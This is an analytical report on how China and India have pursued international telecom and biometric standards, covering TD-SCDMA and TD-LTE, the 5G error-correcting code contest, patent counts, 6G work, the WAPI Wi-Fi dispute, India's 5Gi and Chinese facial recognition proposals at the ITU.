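|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 2010 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 44% |
| 2011 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 36.3 | 40% |
| 2012 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 38% |
| 2013 | 191.6 | 122.6 | 103.1 | 46% |

China Mobile had more than 70 per cent of the country's 2G customers throughout these years. Its much lower share of 3G suggests that many people avoided TD-SCDMA when they had a choice. One reason was a shortage of handsets. Kshetri and colleagues count about 100 TD-SCDMA models in May 2008, compared with more than 650 for W-CDMA a year earlier. The jump in 2013 may be partly due to the iPhone, which became available on China Mobile's network around that time.

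TD-SCDMA was barely used outside China. Whalley and colleagues mention a trial network in South Korea and a commercial one in Italy, but Kshetri and colleagues list China Mobile as the only operator in June 2008. At the end of 2011, TD-SCDMA served 0.9 per cent of the world's mobile subscribers, compared with 16 per cent for W-CDMA. China was not yet a standard-maker, although the ITU and 3GPP had accepted its standard and almost 200 million Chinese phone users had adopted it.

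Whalley and colleagues nevertheless expected the lessons of the negotiation to help with later technologies. That is plausible, since Chinese engineers had learned the procedures of the ITU and 3GPP, and Datang still holds a portfolio of 5G patents. But those engineers might also have learned a good deal in the same years if China had licensed W-CDMA in 2002 and had them work on improving it.

### TD-LTE: the time-division half of 4G

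For the fourth generation, China kept the time-division principle but gave up on a separate standard. 3GPP's LTE has two modes. One uses paired bands, and the other, TD-LTE, uses a single band. They share most of their design, so one chip can handle both.

China supported TD-LTE with research subsidies and priority in licensing, much as it had TD-SCDMA, but TD-LTE did much better abroad. By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted it. The Japanese operator Softbank ran a compatible version alongside ordinary LTE to spread its traffic over two networks, and Apple made an iPhone that worked on China Mobile's 4G network.

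TD-LTE was one of two modes of the LTE specification, which European, American, Japanese and Korean companies had also helped write. Marukawa describes it as China's refusal to join the rest of the world and compares its 23 operators with LTE's 260. This makes the two modes look like rival standards, though the comparison does show that TD-LTE was less widely used. Even Compass Lexecon's favourable account of China's progress puts the 3G and 4G years under the heading "Following international standards".

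Marukawa also argues that winning a contest over standards had become less valuable. On this view, competition over a standard is fierce when the market is large and switching is expensive. In the 1990s, a customer who changed network type had to buy a new phone. By 2013, China Mobile was selling handsets that worked on five kinds of network, including those of its rivals. If users can switch easily, patent holders cannot charge much, and a country gains little from having its own standard. Apple had not helped develop 2G, 3G or 4G, yet by 2013 it was the world's second-largest smartphone maker.

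The argument works well for rival standards and explains why so few people suffered from TD-SCDMA's weakness, but it works less well when there is only one standard. With a single global 5G system, a phone maker can't avoid a patent by switching to a competing network, and the owners of essential patents can charge every manufacturer, so it matters whose methods go into the standard. Apple seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since its engineers now help run the 6G discussions in 3GPP.

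### The contest over 5G codes

The best-known fight inside 3GPP was over error-correcting codes. Radio signals pick up noise, so some of the bits a phone receives are wrong or missing. The sender therefore adds extra bits that let the receiver work out the original message. The crudest method is to send every bit three times and take the majority value, which triples the traffic. A good code gives the same protection with far fewer extra bits, so an operator can serve more customers with the same spectrum.

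3G and 4G used turbo codes to protect user data from transmission errors. For 5G, companies proposed two main alternatives. In a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, each extra bit records whether a small group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The receiver checks the groups repeatedly, correcting a few errors each time, until all the checks pass. Many of these checks can run at the same time, which suits very fast downloads.

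Polar codes work differently. Erdal Arıkan, a professor at Bilkent University in Ankara, Turkey, invented them. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) explains the principle with a pair of bits. Suppose that a channel loses each bit with probability one half. The sender replaces the first bit with the sum of the two (1 if they differ, 0 if they are the same) and sends the second unchanged. The receiver needs both transmissions to recover the first bit, so it fails three-quarters of the time. Once it knows the first bit, either transmission is enough to recover the second, so it fails only one-quarter of the time. The average failure rate is still one half, but the second bit is now more reliable and the first less.

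Repeating the step widens the gap. After three rounds there are eight positions, of which the best fails about 0.4 per cent of the time and the worst 99.6 per cent. The sender puts the data in the good positions and fills the bad ones with zeros, which the receiver knows in advance. With enough rounds, nearly every position becomes either almost perfect or useless, and the code approaches the theoretical limit for the channel. But the decoder works through the positions one after another, which makes high speeds harder to reach.

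Huawei led the push for polar codes, with support from other Chinese firms. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the companies backing LDPC, and some others preferred to keep turbo codes. At a meeting in Reno, Nevada, in November 2016, 3GPP settled the codes for mobile broadband, the service that ordinary phones use. It chose LDPC for user data and polar codes for control information, the short messages that tell a phone when and on which frequencies to send and listen. Decisions on other uses, such as connected machines, came later. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), a consultancy's report from the meeting, calls the result an agreement "of sorts".

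3GPP's rules made a split of this kind likely. A proposal needs 71 per cent of the vote to pass, so any group with 30 per cent could have stopped the other side from winning everything. Bioglio and colleagues describe the details of such standards as often the result of "a quid pro quo among companies". The split was also technically reasonable, because control messages are short and do not need the high speeds at which LDPC excels.

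The outcome was only partly a Chinese victory, though it is sometimes presented as one. Most of the traffic on a 5G network uses LDPC, which Huawei's side had opposed for at least some of that traffic, and the idea behind polar codes is Turkish. But every 5G phone contains a polar decoder, because a phone has to read its control messages before it can receive any data. Turning the invention into a standard also took considerable engineering. Arıkan's method ranks the positions in a code by reliability, and the ranking normally changes with the length of the code and the quality of the signal. 3GPP's engineers found one ranking of 1,024 positions that works for all conditions, which Bioglio and colleagues consider probably the most lasting legacy of the process. Huawei gained by seeing the value of a foreign idea early and doing the engineering that others would need.

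### How much of 5G is Chinese

China's share of 5G patents is usually put at about 40 per cent. Compass Lexecon reports that Chinese holders owned 40.8 per cent of the 5G patent families declared to ETSI in December 2024. A patent family is a set of patents in different countries for the same invention. In March 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, put Huawei's share of the world total at 12.4 per cent, ZTE's at 7.0 per cent, Oppo's at 4.4 per cent and Datang's at 3.8 per cent.

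These shares depend on what patent owners declare. ETSI requires members to disclose patents that may be essential to a standard, but it does not check whether they are. A company that doesn't declare a patent may later have trouble enforcing it, while an unnecessary declaration has almost no downside. Companies also make declarations while engineers are still writing the standard. The patented method may then be left out of the final version, or the patent office may grant a narrower patent than the company applied for.

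A firm can declare more patent families than a rival and still hold fewer essential ones. If one firm declares 1,000 families and 15 per cent prove essential, it has 150 essential families. If another declares 500 and 40 per cent prove essential, it has 200. The ETSI count does not show whether the families declared by Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE are more or less likely to prove essential than their rivals'.

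Compass Lexecon calls the growth in declared patents a close proxy for the growth in licensing revenue, but gives no revenue figures to support this. The two can easily diverge, because many large holders license each other's patents, and a company with a huge portfolio may use it mainly to reduce the licensing fees it pays.

Counts of accepted contributions don't depend on judging whether a patent is essential to the standard. According to the slides, Chinese firms had supplied 34 per cent of the adopted proposals from the world's ten largest contributors by the end of March 2024. Their share among all contributors may be different. The figure is consistent with Strategy Analytics' independent ranking, which Huawei led. Together with the patent counts and the polar decision, it supports a fairly firm conclusion that Chinese companies are among the main contributors to 5G. The evidence does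 not establish that they are the leading contributors, let alone that they control the standard.

### 6G starts from the same codes

3GPP began its technical study of 6G in mid-2025. In June 2026, more than 590 delegates met in Singapore and agreed to settle the scope of the first 6G radio specifications in March 2027 and complete the specifications in March 2029, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* predicts the first commercial systems in 2030.

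The dispute over codes has not returned in 6G. 3GPP's brief for the study made LDPC and polar codes the starting point, and the June meeting kept LDPC for data and polar codes for control. The main addition is a third "base graph", a template for building LDPC codes of different lengths. It should let a chip decode very fast downloads with less circuitry, according to Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* (2026). Each side in the Reno contest has kept its share, and companies that own patents on these codes have a good chance of collecting royalties for another generation.

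Chinese engineers are prominent in this work. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025) records that ZTE and Apple jointly moderated the coding discussions in October 2025. By February 2026 ZTE was the sole moderator. A moderator collects the companies' positions and drafts compromise texts, so it has influence over which options are considered but cannot choose between them.

Company positions in 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) do not split by country. Huawei proposed extending LDPC to higher speeds only if companies first show a need for it. Ericsson of Sweden warned that a decoder for the third template could take up chip space. Taiwan's MediaTek wanted a new design with more than twice the peak speed of 5G, and India's Jio Platforms sent detailed advice on how to compare the candidates. Fourteen companies and institutes, including Huawei, ZTE, Samsung, Apple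 and Vodafone, discussed how to measure chip efficiency.

No one from a Chinese company holds any of the most senior 3GPP posts that influence 6G's radio and system design. Samsung's Younsun Kim chairs the radio group, and Intel's Puneet Jain chairs the group for services and system design, according to *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026). Jain wrote those slides with Wanshi Chen, Kim's predecessor, who now heads cellular standards at Apple.

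The Chinese government works on matters outside the specifications, such as spectrum and trials. At the ITU's 2023 radio conference, China argued for giving mobile services 6,425 to 7,125 MHz, close to the band around 7 GHz that 3GPP is considering for 6G. Only states can vote there, so a company's skill at 3GPP helps little. At home, the industry ministry and provincial governments launched a 6G pilot programme in November 2026 in eight regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Xinhua's *China ranks among global leaders in 6G patent applications* (2026) also reports that Wen Ku, chairman of the China Communications Standards Association, called for 6G to continue the globally unified standards that had made equipment cheaper since 3G. His account omits the years when China kept W-CDMA off its own market. A unified standard is nevertheless in China's interest now, because Huawei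 and ZTE would lose foreign customers in a split and fewer manufacturers would need Chinese patents.

Xinhua's headline claim is weaker than it looks, since no patent can be essential to 6G until 3GPP has written the specifications. Compass Lexecon ranks Huawei second in the world for 6G patent applications, with 3,435. These applications reflect how much research the company has done, but their value will depend on which methods 3GPP adopts between 2027 and 2029.

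## Two national wireless standards that did not spread: China's WAPI and India's 5Gi

The ITU approved China's TD-SCDMA, but in 2006 the members of ISO and IEC voted down WAPI, a Wi-Fi security standard that China developed in the same years as TD-SCDMA. Chinese companies were still writing guides to WAPI in 2025. India later developed 5Gi, a version of 5G meant for villages. The ITU published 5Gi in February 2021, and 3GPP absorbed it 13 months later. India gave up its separate text in return for a small change to the common one. Neither WAPI nor 5Gi found users abroad.

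### The flaw in early Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi products follow 802.11, a family of IEEE specifications that ISO and IEC also publish as an international standard. Anyone within range can pick up a Wi-Fi signal, so the first version, from 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). The sender adds a stream of seemingly random bits, the keystream, to each message. The receiver generates the same keystream from a shared key and removes it. The method is safe only if the keystream never repeats. If two messages use the same keystream, an eavesdropper who intercepts both can combine them so that the keystream cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two original texts. Anyone who can guess one text can then read the other.

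WEP varied the keystream by attaching a 24-bit number to the key for each packet of data. An access point sending 1,000 packets a second uses up all 16.8 million or so possible values in less than five hours. In 2001 researchers also showed how to recover the key from intercepted traffic. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies Wi-Fi products, announced a stopgap in October 2002, but IEEE's full replacement, the 802.11i amendment, was not ready until June 2004. *Balancing Between ‘De Facto’ and ‘De Jure’ in Standard-setting Strategy* (Yan and Li, 2018), which compares WAPI with TD-SCDMA, reports that security worries kept Wi-Fi out of the 2004 Athens Olympics.

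China's information industry ministry commissioned a national wireless standard in August 2001. A working group led by IWNCOMM, a security company in Xi'an, finished a draft in three months. Its method, WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI), uses a separate server to check the credentials of both the user's device and the access point. A device can therefore detect a fake access point, which it could not do under WEP.

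WAPI had weaknesses of its own. Chaplin, Qi and colleagues (2005) reviewed the text for IEEE in *Comments on WAPI* and found that it contained "useful technology". But when devices connected directly to each other, without an access point, they all used the same key and started counting packets from the same number, so the keystream would repeat, the fault WAPI should have removed. The reviewers worked for Intel, Broadcom and other companies with a stake in 802.11i, but any cryptographer with the text could check this criticism of the design.

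### A compulsory standard with a secret cipher

China published WAPI as a national standard on 12 May 2003. On 1 December, the day it was due to take effect, two government agencies announced that from June 2004 nobody could import or sell wireless network products without a certificate of compliance. Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing High Court upholds China’s first-ever SEP injunction in Iwncomm v. Sony* gives these dates.

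The standard did not include the encryption algorithm, which the government kept secret. A foreign manufacturer that needed it had to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, as Ellinger (2006) noted in slides for Stanford University. Those companies were potential competitors, and Tech Monitor, citing IEEE documents, reported that a partnership could put a foreign firm's intellectual property at risk. Chaplin and colleagues' more basic objection was that an international standard has to specify every algorithm it uses, and that a cipher cannot stay secret for long inside a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

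China had considerable leverage. According to Yan and Li, its Wi-Fi market was worth about $600 million in 2003 and was the fastest growing in the world. In February 2004 Texas Instruments, Intel's rival in chips, said it would support WAPI, and some Taiwanese manufacturers followed. Intel refused, although the rule would have kept its Centrino laptops out of the Chinese market. InternetNews' *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* reported that the Wi-Fi Alliance had threatened to "consider" suspending sales of wireless chips to China.

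The US government then took up the companies' case, and on 2 March the secretary of state, Colin Powell, wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers to demand that China abandon WAPI. According to USTR, China agreed at trade talks in April to suspend the requirement indefinitely and to revise the standard in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms. China formally suspended the requirement on 29 April.

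No WTO panel ruled on the dispute. Because 802.11 was already an international standard, China would have had to show that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. WEP's known flaws gave China an arguable case, at least until IEEE finished 802.11i. China would have found it much harder to justify making foreign companies work with selected domestic ones to obtain the cipher.

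### The ISO/IEC ballot

China submitted WAPI to the joint committee JTC 1 in July 2004. Yan and Li, drawing on a Chinese engineer's account, describe several obstacles. The US embassy refused visas to Chinese experts who wanted to attend a meeting in Florida that November. In February 2005 a meeting in Frankfurt declined to discuss the Chinese text and suggested that China join IEEE's work, and the Chinese delegation walked out. ISO and IEC eventually agreed to ballot WAPI and 802.11i in parallel, under a fast-track process that ran from October 2005 to 7 March 2006.

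IEEE cannot vote at ISO, but its engineers know the people who can. According to the November 2005 minutes of IEEE 802.11 (2005), the group that writes the Wi-Fi specifications, members reviewed the list of voting countries and noted they needed "enough members to block". In a straw poll, they also voted 11 to 3 to call China's algorithm "undisclosed" rather than "secret". China declassified the algorithm in January 2006, about two months before voting closed.

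Published counts of the vote differ, but all show WAPI losing heavily. Silicon Semiconductor's *China's fight for international standards* counts 8 of 30 national bodies in favour of WAPI and 24 of 31 in favour of 802.11i. InformationWeek reports 22 per cent for WAPI and 86 per cent for 802.11i, and China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives WAPI 8 votes out of 25. The figures probably differ in how they treat abstentions and countries outside the committee. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some members backed both proposals, as the Dutch magazine Computable pointed out.

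IEEE's margin was narrower than it appears from these figures, because a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If the seven bodies that did not support 802.11i all voted no, the opposition came to 23 per cent, and one more country switching from yes to no would have raised it to 26 per cent. China may therefore have been close to blocking 802.11i, although it had little chance of passing its own text.

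Some members commented that WAPI's development had been relatively closed, that parts of the technology were undisclosed, and that it appeared incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. New Zealand nevertheless called parts of WAPI "potentially valuable additions" to the international standard, and several countries hoped the two sides would harmonise their texts. Some also mentioned the intense lobbying. *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused* reported that month that the Chinese group behind the proposal had accused IEEE of "dirty tricks". China had also written to ISO members during the ballot, though such canvassing is ordinary in standards work. China appealed without success, and ISO and IEC published 802.11i in July 2006.

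China tried again in October 2008, when its national body issued a position paper asking for WAPI to become a separate international standard and saying that China would not adopt 802.11i. IEEE 802, the parent of the Wi-Fi group, renewed its offer to consider the technology within its own process. China resubmitted WAPI in October 2009 and won a majority in January 2010, with the American and British bodies as the main opponents, according to Linux Wireless. The project then stalled. Only five countries, including China, had committed to working on it, and two of them took no part in resolving the comments. China withdrew the proposal in late 2011.

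### WAPI in phones sold in China

The ministry that licenses mobile phones got manufacturers to adopt WAPI, which the suspended mandate had not done. For several years it had refused to approve phones with Wi-Fi, and the first iPhone that Apple officially sold in China, in 2009, had none. Around that year the ministry began approving Wi-Fi phones, but only if they passed a WAPI test. It never published a legal basis for the test, according to Wolters Kluwer. Apple added WAPI to the iPhone in 2010.

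To use WAPI, however, a phone needs an access point and an authentication server that support the standard, and few networks in China have them. Almost every phone sold in China therefore came to include a function its owner was unlikely to use.

WAPI still had commercial value for IWNCOMM, which owned a patent on its method of connecting securely. IWNCOMM had allowed Qualcomm to make chips that supported WAPI, but Wolters Kluwer's *Patent Exhaustion, Implied License and Contributory Infringement* notes that their contract did not expressly cover this patent. Sony bought the chips and put them in its phones. After six years of licensing talks, IWNCOMM sued Sony in 2015. According to JD Supra, Sony conceded that it could not get a phone approved without the WAPI test.

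In March 2018 the Beijing High Court upheld, on narrow grounds, a permanent injunction against Sony and damages of about 9 million yuan ($1.3 million). The patent covers steps carried out by a phone, an access point and a server together. Sony's customers controlled only the phone, so the court found that they had not infringed the patent. It found that Sony had infringed it in the laboratory, where its engineers tested the WAPI function with all three devices. The patent holder thus collected damages for tests of a feature that the government required but few people used, so judging WAPI by patent income alone would overestimate its success.

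WAPI's supporters have kept it up to date. The WAPI Alliance's *无线局域网产品工程化实现指南* (2025) explains how to combine WAPI with 802.11be, the specification behind Wi-Fi 7, and lists Qualcomm's Chinese subsidiary among its drafters. In mid-2026 Bayton, a database of the software on Android phones, still recorded a WAPI certificate manager on some vivo and TCL models.

In 2022 someone from IWNCOMM was convenor of the ISO/IEC working group on wireless networks. China nevertheless voted against adopting the 2020 edition of IEEE's Wi-Fi specification, according to IEEE's *8802-2020 FDIS Ballot comments and responses* (2022). The position would add one to China's official count of such posts, but it had not brought WAPI closer to adoption.

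### Why villages needed a different signal

India's 5Gi began as an attempt to improve coverage in the countryside, where masts are far apart and many users are indoors or moving slowly. A phone transmits with about a fifth of a watt and a mast with tens of watts, so at the edge of a large cell the phone can still receive the mast's signal, but its own signal is too weak for the mast to use.

The Telecommunications Standards Development Society, India (TSDSI), founded in 2013, represents the country in 3GPP. From 2016 its members from universities, research institutes and companies worked on what they called "low-mobility large-cell" coverage. The ITU's usual rural test for 5G assumed masts about 1.7 kilometres apart. In 2017 the ITU added a case that India had sought, with masts 6 kilometres apart.

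The main technical idea in 5Gi was to let the phone transmit at higher power without a better amplifier. An amplifier distorts any part of a signal that exceeds its limit, so if a signal has high peaks, the phone must lower its average power to keep them within that limit. A signal of nearly constant strength can stay close to the maximum all the time.

Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) sends one bit at a time by choosing between two opposite positions of a radio wave. Moving from one position to the other takes the signal through zero, so its strength swings widely. Pi/2-BPSK turns the pair of positions by 90 degrees for each new bit, so consecutive positions are always a quarter-turn apart and the signal never has to pass through zero. A filter smooths out some of the remaining variation. Pi/2-BPSK is slower than the next simplest method because it carries only one bit per symbol, half as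 many.

A small gain in power can matter in a large cell. If the smoother signal lets a phone double its average power, and signal strength falls with the 3.5th power of distance, a typical value outside cities, the range grows by 22 per cent (2^(1/3.5) ≈ 1.22) and the area that one mast covers grows by almost half. The actual gain depends on the phone's amplifier and the frequency.

3GPP's 5G specifications already included pi/2-BPSK for data. A phone also sends reference signals, known patterns that the base station uses to measure how the signal is distorted on its way from the phone. If these have higher peaks than the data, they limit the power of the whole transmission. TSDSI's *Consolidated Changes*, part of its submission to the ITU, proposed a different reference signal for pi/2-BPSK and three other changes to the handling of bandwidth and reference signals. The rest of 5Gi was 3GPP's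 text.

Outside groups evaluated the proposals for the ITU. The Wireless World Research Forum partially evaluated TSDSI's proposal, including by simulating 20 phones on a train travelling at 500 kilometres an hour. In February 2021 the ITU published 5Gi among its first 5G technologies, alongside 3GPP's.

### From ITU approval to merger

India's 5Gi standard was now internationally recognised, but its main users did not want it. Indian mobile operators and international equipment makers objected that ordinary 5G phones and base stations would need changes to support it. Manufacturers would have to design and test products for India alone, which would raise prices and might delay the country's networks. Unmodified phones might also work poorly on a network that relied on the changes.

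TSDSI's list of changes was short, which weakened the case for a separate standard but also weakened the objection about cost, since manufacturers could keep most of their existing designs. In 2021 the government encouraged operators to include 5Gi in their trials but did not require them to use it.

In December 2021, 3GPP and TSDSI agreed to merge their specifications. According to 3GPP (2021), its radio group endorsed two changes to clarify the use of pi/2-BPSK in Release 17, the next edition of its specifications. TSDSI promised to use the merged specifications in India and to stop updating 5Gi at the ITU. 3GPP also amended the aims of its existing study of pi/2-BPSK. It approved the changes in March 2022, before India's operators launched 5G that October.

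TSDSI (2022) announced the merger as the first time global wireless standards had included key innovations from Indian entities, and expected India to "gain enormously" in rural coverage and research. 3GPP described the same changes as clarifications, which is more modest and probably more accurate, since each of its releases contains a great many change requests. TSDSI gave no figures for patents or licence income, but its members gained experience of taking a proposal through the ITU and 3GPP.

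It is unclear how widely operators use the feature, which works only if both the phone and the base station support it and the operator switches it on. Operators can also cover the countryside in other ways, such as by using low radio frequencies, whose signals travel further. So although 3GPP accepted India's text in Release 17, village coverage may not have improved because of it.

### Openness, timing, allies and the home market

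Drawing partly on interviews with 29 officials, engineers and academics, Yan and Li explain WAPI's failure by comparing it with TD-SCDMA, which they count as a success. TD-SCDMA had years of development, Siemens as a partner, compatibility with existing core networks and two rivals that were fighting each other, while WAPI had a single Chinese developer, a secret algorithm and one well-organised opponent. The government made WAPI compulsory before it had a following, but gave TD-SCDMA most of its support after the ITU had accepted it.

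The comparison is persuasive about the committees but less so about the market. TD-SCDMA hardly spread abroad, so it was a success only if ITU approval and a protected home market count as success. Cooperation also left Chinese companies with only about 7 per cent of TD-SCDMA's patents, by Yan and Li's estimate. The interviews may favour TD-SCDMA too, because many of its engineers were still working on the technology while WAPI's had left the field. But the comments that countries attached to their 2006 votes, before anyone had written the history, support the criticism of WAPI's secrecy.

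5Gi was far more open than WAPI. Its changes were public, companies and outside evaluators could test them, and they amended a specification that the rest of the world already used. This is largely why 3GPP could absorb it in three months. WAPI could have taken a similar route. Chaplin and colleagues pointed out that 802.11i let any country add its own encryption without IEEE's consent and still have its devices work with everyone else's. China would have had its own cipher inside Wi-Fi, but it would have lost the separate standard from which its companies hoped to earn royalties.

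WAPI's timing was good at first. China published it 13 months before IEEE ratified 802.11i, when Wi-Fi users had only stopgap security. By the time of the ballot, 802.11i was finished and products using it were on sale. 5Gi reached the ITU's list about two years after the first commercial 5G networks opened abroad. India had not yet built any 5G networks, so a merger did not require anyone there to replace equipment.

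Both standards had few allies. An alliance of 22 companies, including China's four largest telecoms operators, formed around WAPI as the ballot ended, but Yan and Li found that the operators cared only about 3G. Indian researchers and the telecommunications ministry backed 5Gi, but the operators who would have paid for it opposed it.

The two governments used their home markets differently. China threatened to close its market. The threat won over a few chipmakers and later got WAPI into phones, but it was of little use at ISO, where most members had no reason to favour a Chinese cipher. India never made 5Gi compulsory. The possibility of a mandate probably gave manufacturers a reason to settle, though 3GPP might have accepted such small changes anyway.

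China had reasonable grounds for trying WAPI in 2001. Wi-Fi's encryption was broken, no finished replacement existed, and a government can legitimately want its own networks to use a cipher it has examined. Chinese manufacturers were also tired of paying for other countries' standards. Yan and Li cite an estimate that makers of DVD players paid foreign patent holders 3 billion yuan a year before 2000, more than the combined profits of the ten largest makers. These were better reasons for writing a standard than for making it compulsory with a secret cipher. The cipher did better after China declassified it in 2006, and it became part of an ISO/IEC encryption standard in 2021.

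India's attempt had much smaller downsides than China's, mainly the researchers' time and some delay and uncertainty for operators. It also addressed a need that companies selling mostly to richer countries had little reason to prioritize. India had no handset maker as influential as Samsung or Huawei to argue for it in 3GPP. The ITU gave it a forum where governments have influence, and therefore a text it could use in bargaining. But India's operators are large customers of the companies that dominate 3GPP. If the researchers had first won over one of those operators, they might have obtained the same two changes without a national standard.

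## China's facial recognition proposals at the ITU and ISO/IEC

Chinese companies were among the world leaders in facial recognition when they tried to write international standards for it, an advantage Datang had lacked with TD-SCDMA. The ITU took up their best-known proposal in 2017 and dropped it in 2021. By then, ISO and IEC had spent almost two decades writing standards for biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features.

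### Passports and the first biometric standards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted travel documents that a machine could match to the traveller's body. In August 2002 JTC 1 set up a biometrics subcommittee, SC 37, on a proposal from the American National Standards Institute (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). One of its first tasks was to help the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose specifications passports follow. An electronic passport stores the holder's photograph on a chip, which border gates in any country must be able to read. SC 37 therefore specified how to record a face, a fingerprint or an iris as data. It also wrote methods for testing the systems that compare them.

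Governments adopted these formats on a large scale. Grother (2020), in *SC 37 Business Plan 2020*, reported more than 760 million electronic passports in circulation, from over 111 states. He expected ICAO to require a new generation of formats from 2024, which label each item of data so that older gates can handle newer passports. Grother (2025), in *SC 37 Business Plan 2025*, gives the date as 2030. Once so many states have issued documents in one format, even the committee that wrote it needs years to replace it.

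Patrick Grother, who chairs SC 37, works for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. China entered this field late. Its national biometrics committee, which mirrors SC 37, dates from 2013, according to *China's Biometrics Standardization Technical Committee (SAC/TC28/SC37) 2025 Review* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. By January 2024, SC 37 had held 22 plenary meetings, including two each in South Korea and Japan but none in China.

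### What the Chinese companies proposed

China set up a national working group on facial recognition in November 2019, led by the artificial intelligence company SenseTime. Ding (2019), in *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards*, wrote that the government had appointed the company, while the South China Morning Post wrote that it had been elected. Both relied on SenseTime's own announcement. The 27 other members included Tencent, Xiaomi and the camera maker Dahua. The group was to write ethical standards as well as technical ones, at a time when many people in China were complaining about companies that scanned their faces without consent.

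Telecommunications companies led the international effort, which had begun two years earlier. In September 2017 the state-owned operator China Telecom proposed a facial recognition standard to the ITU and attached a first draft, according to the ITU's register of contributions (2017). The ITU added the standard to its work programme that November. In June 2018 China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE, a Beijing university and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly proposed four more clauses, and in September 2019 China Telecom proposed another three. No foreign company signed any of these contributions, whereas Siemens had helped China develop and promote TD-SCDMA.

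The ITU shows its drafts only to members. The public learned what this one contained from documents leaked to the Financial Times, which reported on them at the end of 2019. The draft required systems to store a person's facial features in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. It also suggested uses such as police checks on people in public places and recording employees' attendance. Another suggested use was finding fugitives by comparing a national "fugitive library" with a library of the local population, according to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Regarding Technical Standard-Setting* (2023) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours industry-led standards.

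The database requirement mattered more than the list of uses. A supplier following the standard would have had to build software that assigns a race to each face. Any buyer could then have searched its records for people of one ethnic group, even if it had bought the system to control access to an office. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) reported that China had sent more than a million Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, to re-education camps while developing systems that identify race from facial features.

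The companies also proposed standards for video monitoring and for city and vehicle surveillance. A source close to the ITU told the Financial Times that ZTE's Smart Street 2.0 product closely resembled the proposed standard for smart street lights, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. If the ITU had approved that text, ZTE would have had a compliant product on sale before its rivals.

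### How European governments stopped the text

The editors expected to finish the facial recognition draft by the end of 2019 and then send it through the ITU's fast procedure. The ITU (2023) reminded members in a circular that this procedure is only for texts without policy or regulatory implications.

The ITU work programme entry for *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017) shows that the draft moved to the slower procedure in March 2020. Fourteen European states and the EU asked for this change in a paper for the June meeting, and the meeting confirmed it. Britain sent its own proposals and comments, and Canada and the United States submitted a joint paper on how to proceed. The ITU restricts these papers to members, so the governments' exact reasons are not public.

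The change of procedure probably decided the outcome. China might have won the 70 per cent support it needed, because many states in Africa and Asia buy its equipment. But any one government could then have blocked the text, and at least 14 had already shown they were unhappy with it.

The experts discussed several ways forward in June and July 2020 without reaching consensus, according to ITU (2020). In April 2021 a larger group of 19 European states and the EU proposed ending the work, and the meeting agreed. The draft had spent three and a half years on the programme without reaching a ballot.

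China's other surveillance work at the ITU continued. The meeting that stopped the facial recognition text sent three texts on video surveillance for fast approval, according to ITU (2021). It also started work on Dahua's proposal on training algorithms for surveillance cameras and on a proposal on security requirements from China Telecom and a Beijing university. A text on recognising vehicles, which shared two editors with the facial recognition text, stayed on the fast procedure but was still unfinished in September 2024.

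In January 2022 Germany, Romania and Britain asked the same study group to delete references to recognising emotion, age and gender from a different AI draft. The three governments had apparently concluded that they needed to read these texts before the fast procedure began.

### Why the companies chose the ITU

China had several advantages at the ITU. Only states vote there, so a government's diplomatic and commercial ties count for more than they do in 3GPP or IEEE, where Western companies are strong. Many companies avoid ITU meetings and do their standards work elsewhere, according to ITIF, so proposals face fewer expert critics. Mehwish Ansari of the human rights organisation Article 19 told the Financial Times that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present".

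China Telecom and ZTE may also have chosen the ITU for a simpler reason. They are telecommunications companies, for which the ITU is a natural place to work, and the ITU's study group on multimedia already dealt with video surveillance. SC 37 had its own project on biometrics in surveillance cameras, so a newcomer there would have had to work around what the committee had already written. The ITU accepted China Telecom's proposal within two months.

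The choice of the ITU may have mattered most for poorer countries. The Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, citing experts, that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, said that African states "don't have the resources to develop standards themselves" and so tend to go along with China and the ITU. If so, an approved text could have shaped the law in dozens of countries that took no part in writing it.

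There is little evidence that countries adopt the ITU's surveillance standards. Biometric Update mentions that Uganda bought Huawei cameras with facial recognition, but a government can buy cameras without adopting any standard. Neither Biometric Update nor Axios names a country that has written an ITU surveillance text into a law or a tender. ITIF gives an example that points the other way. In 2012 the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, the examination of the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network. The standard alarmed privacy advocates, but ITIF found it unclear who uses it.

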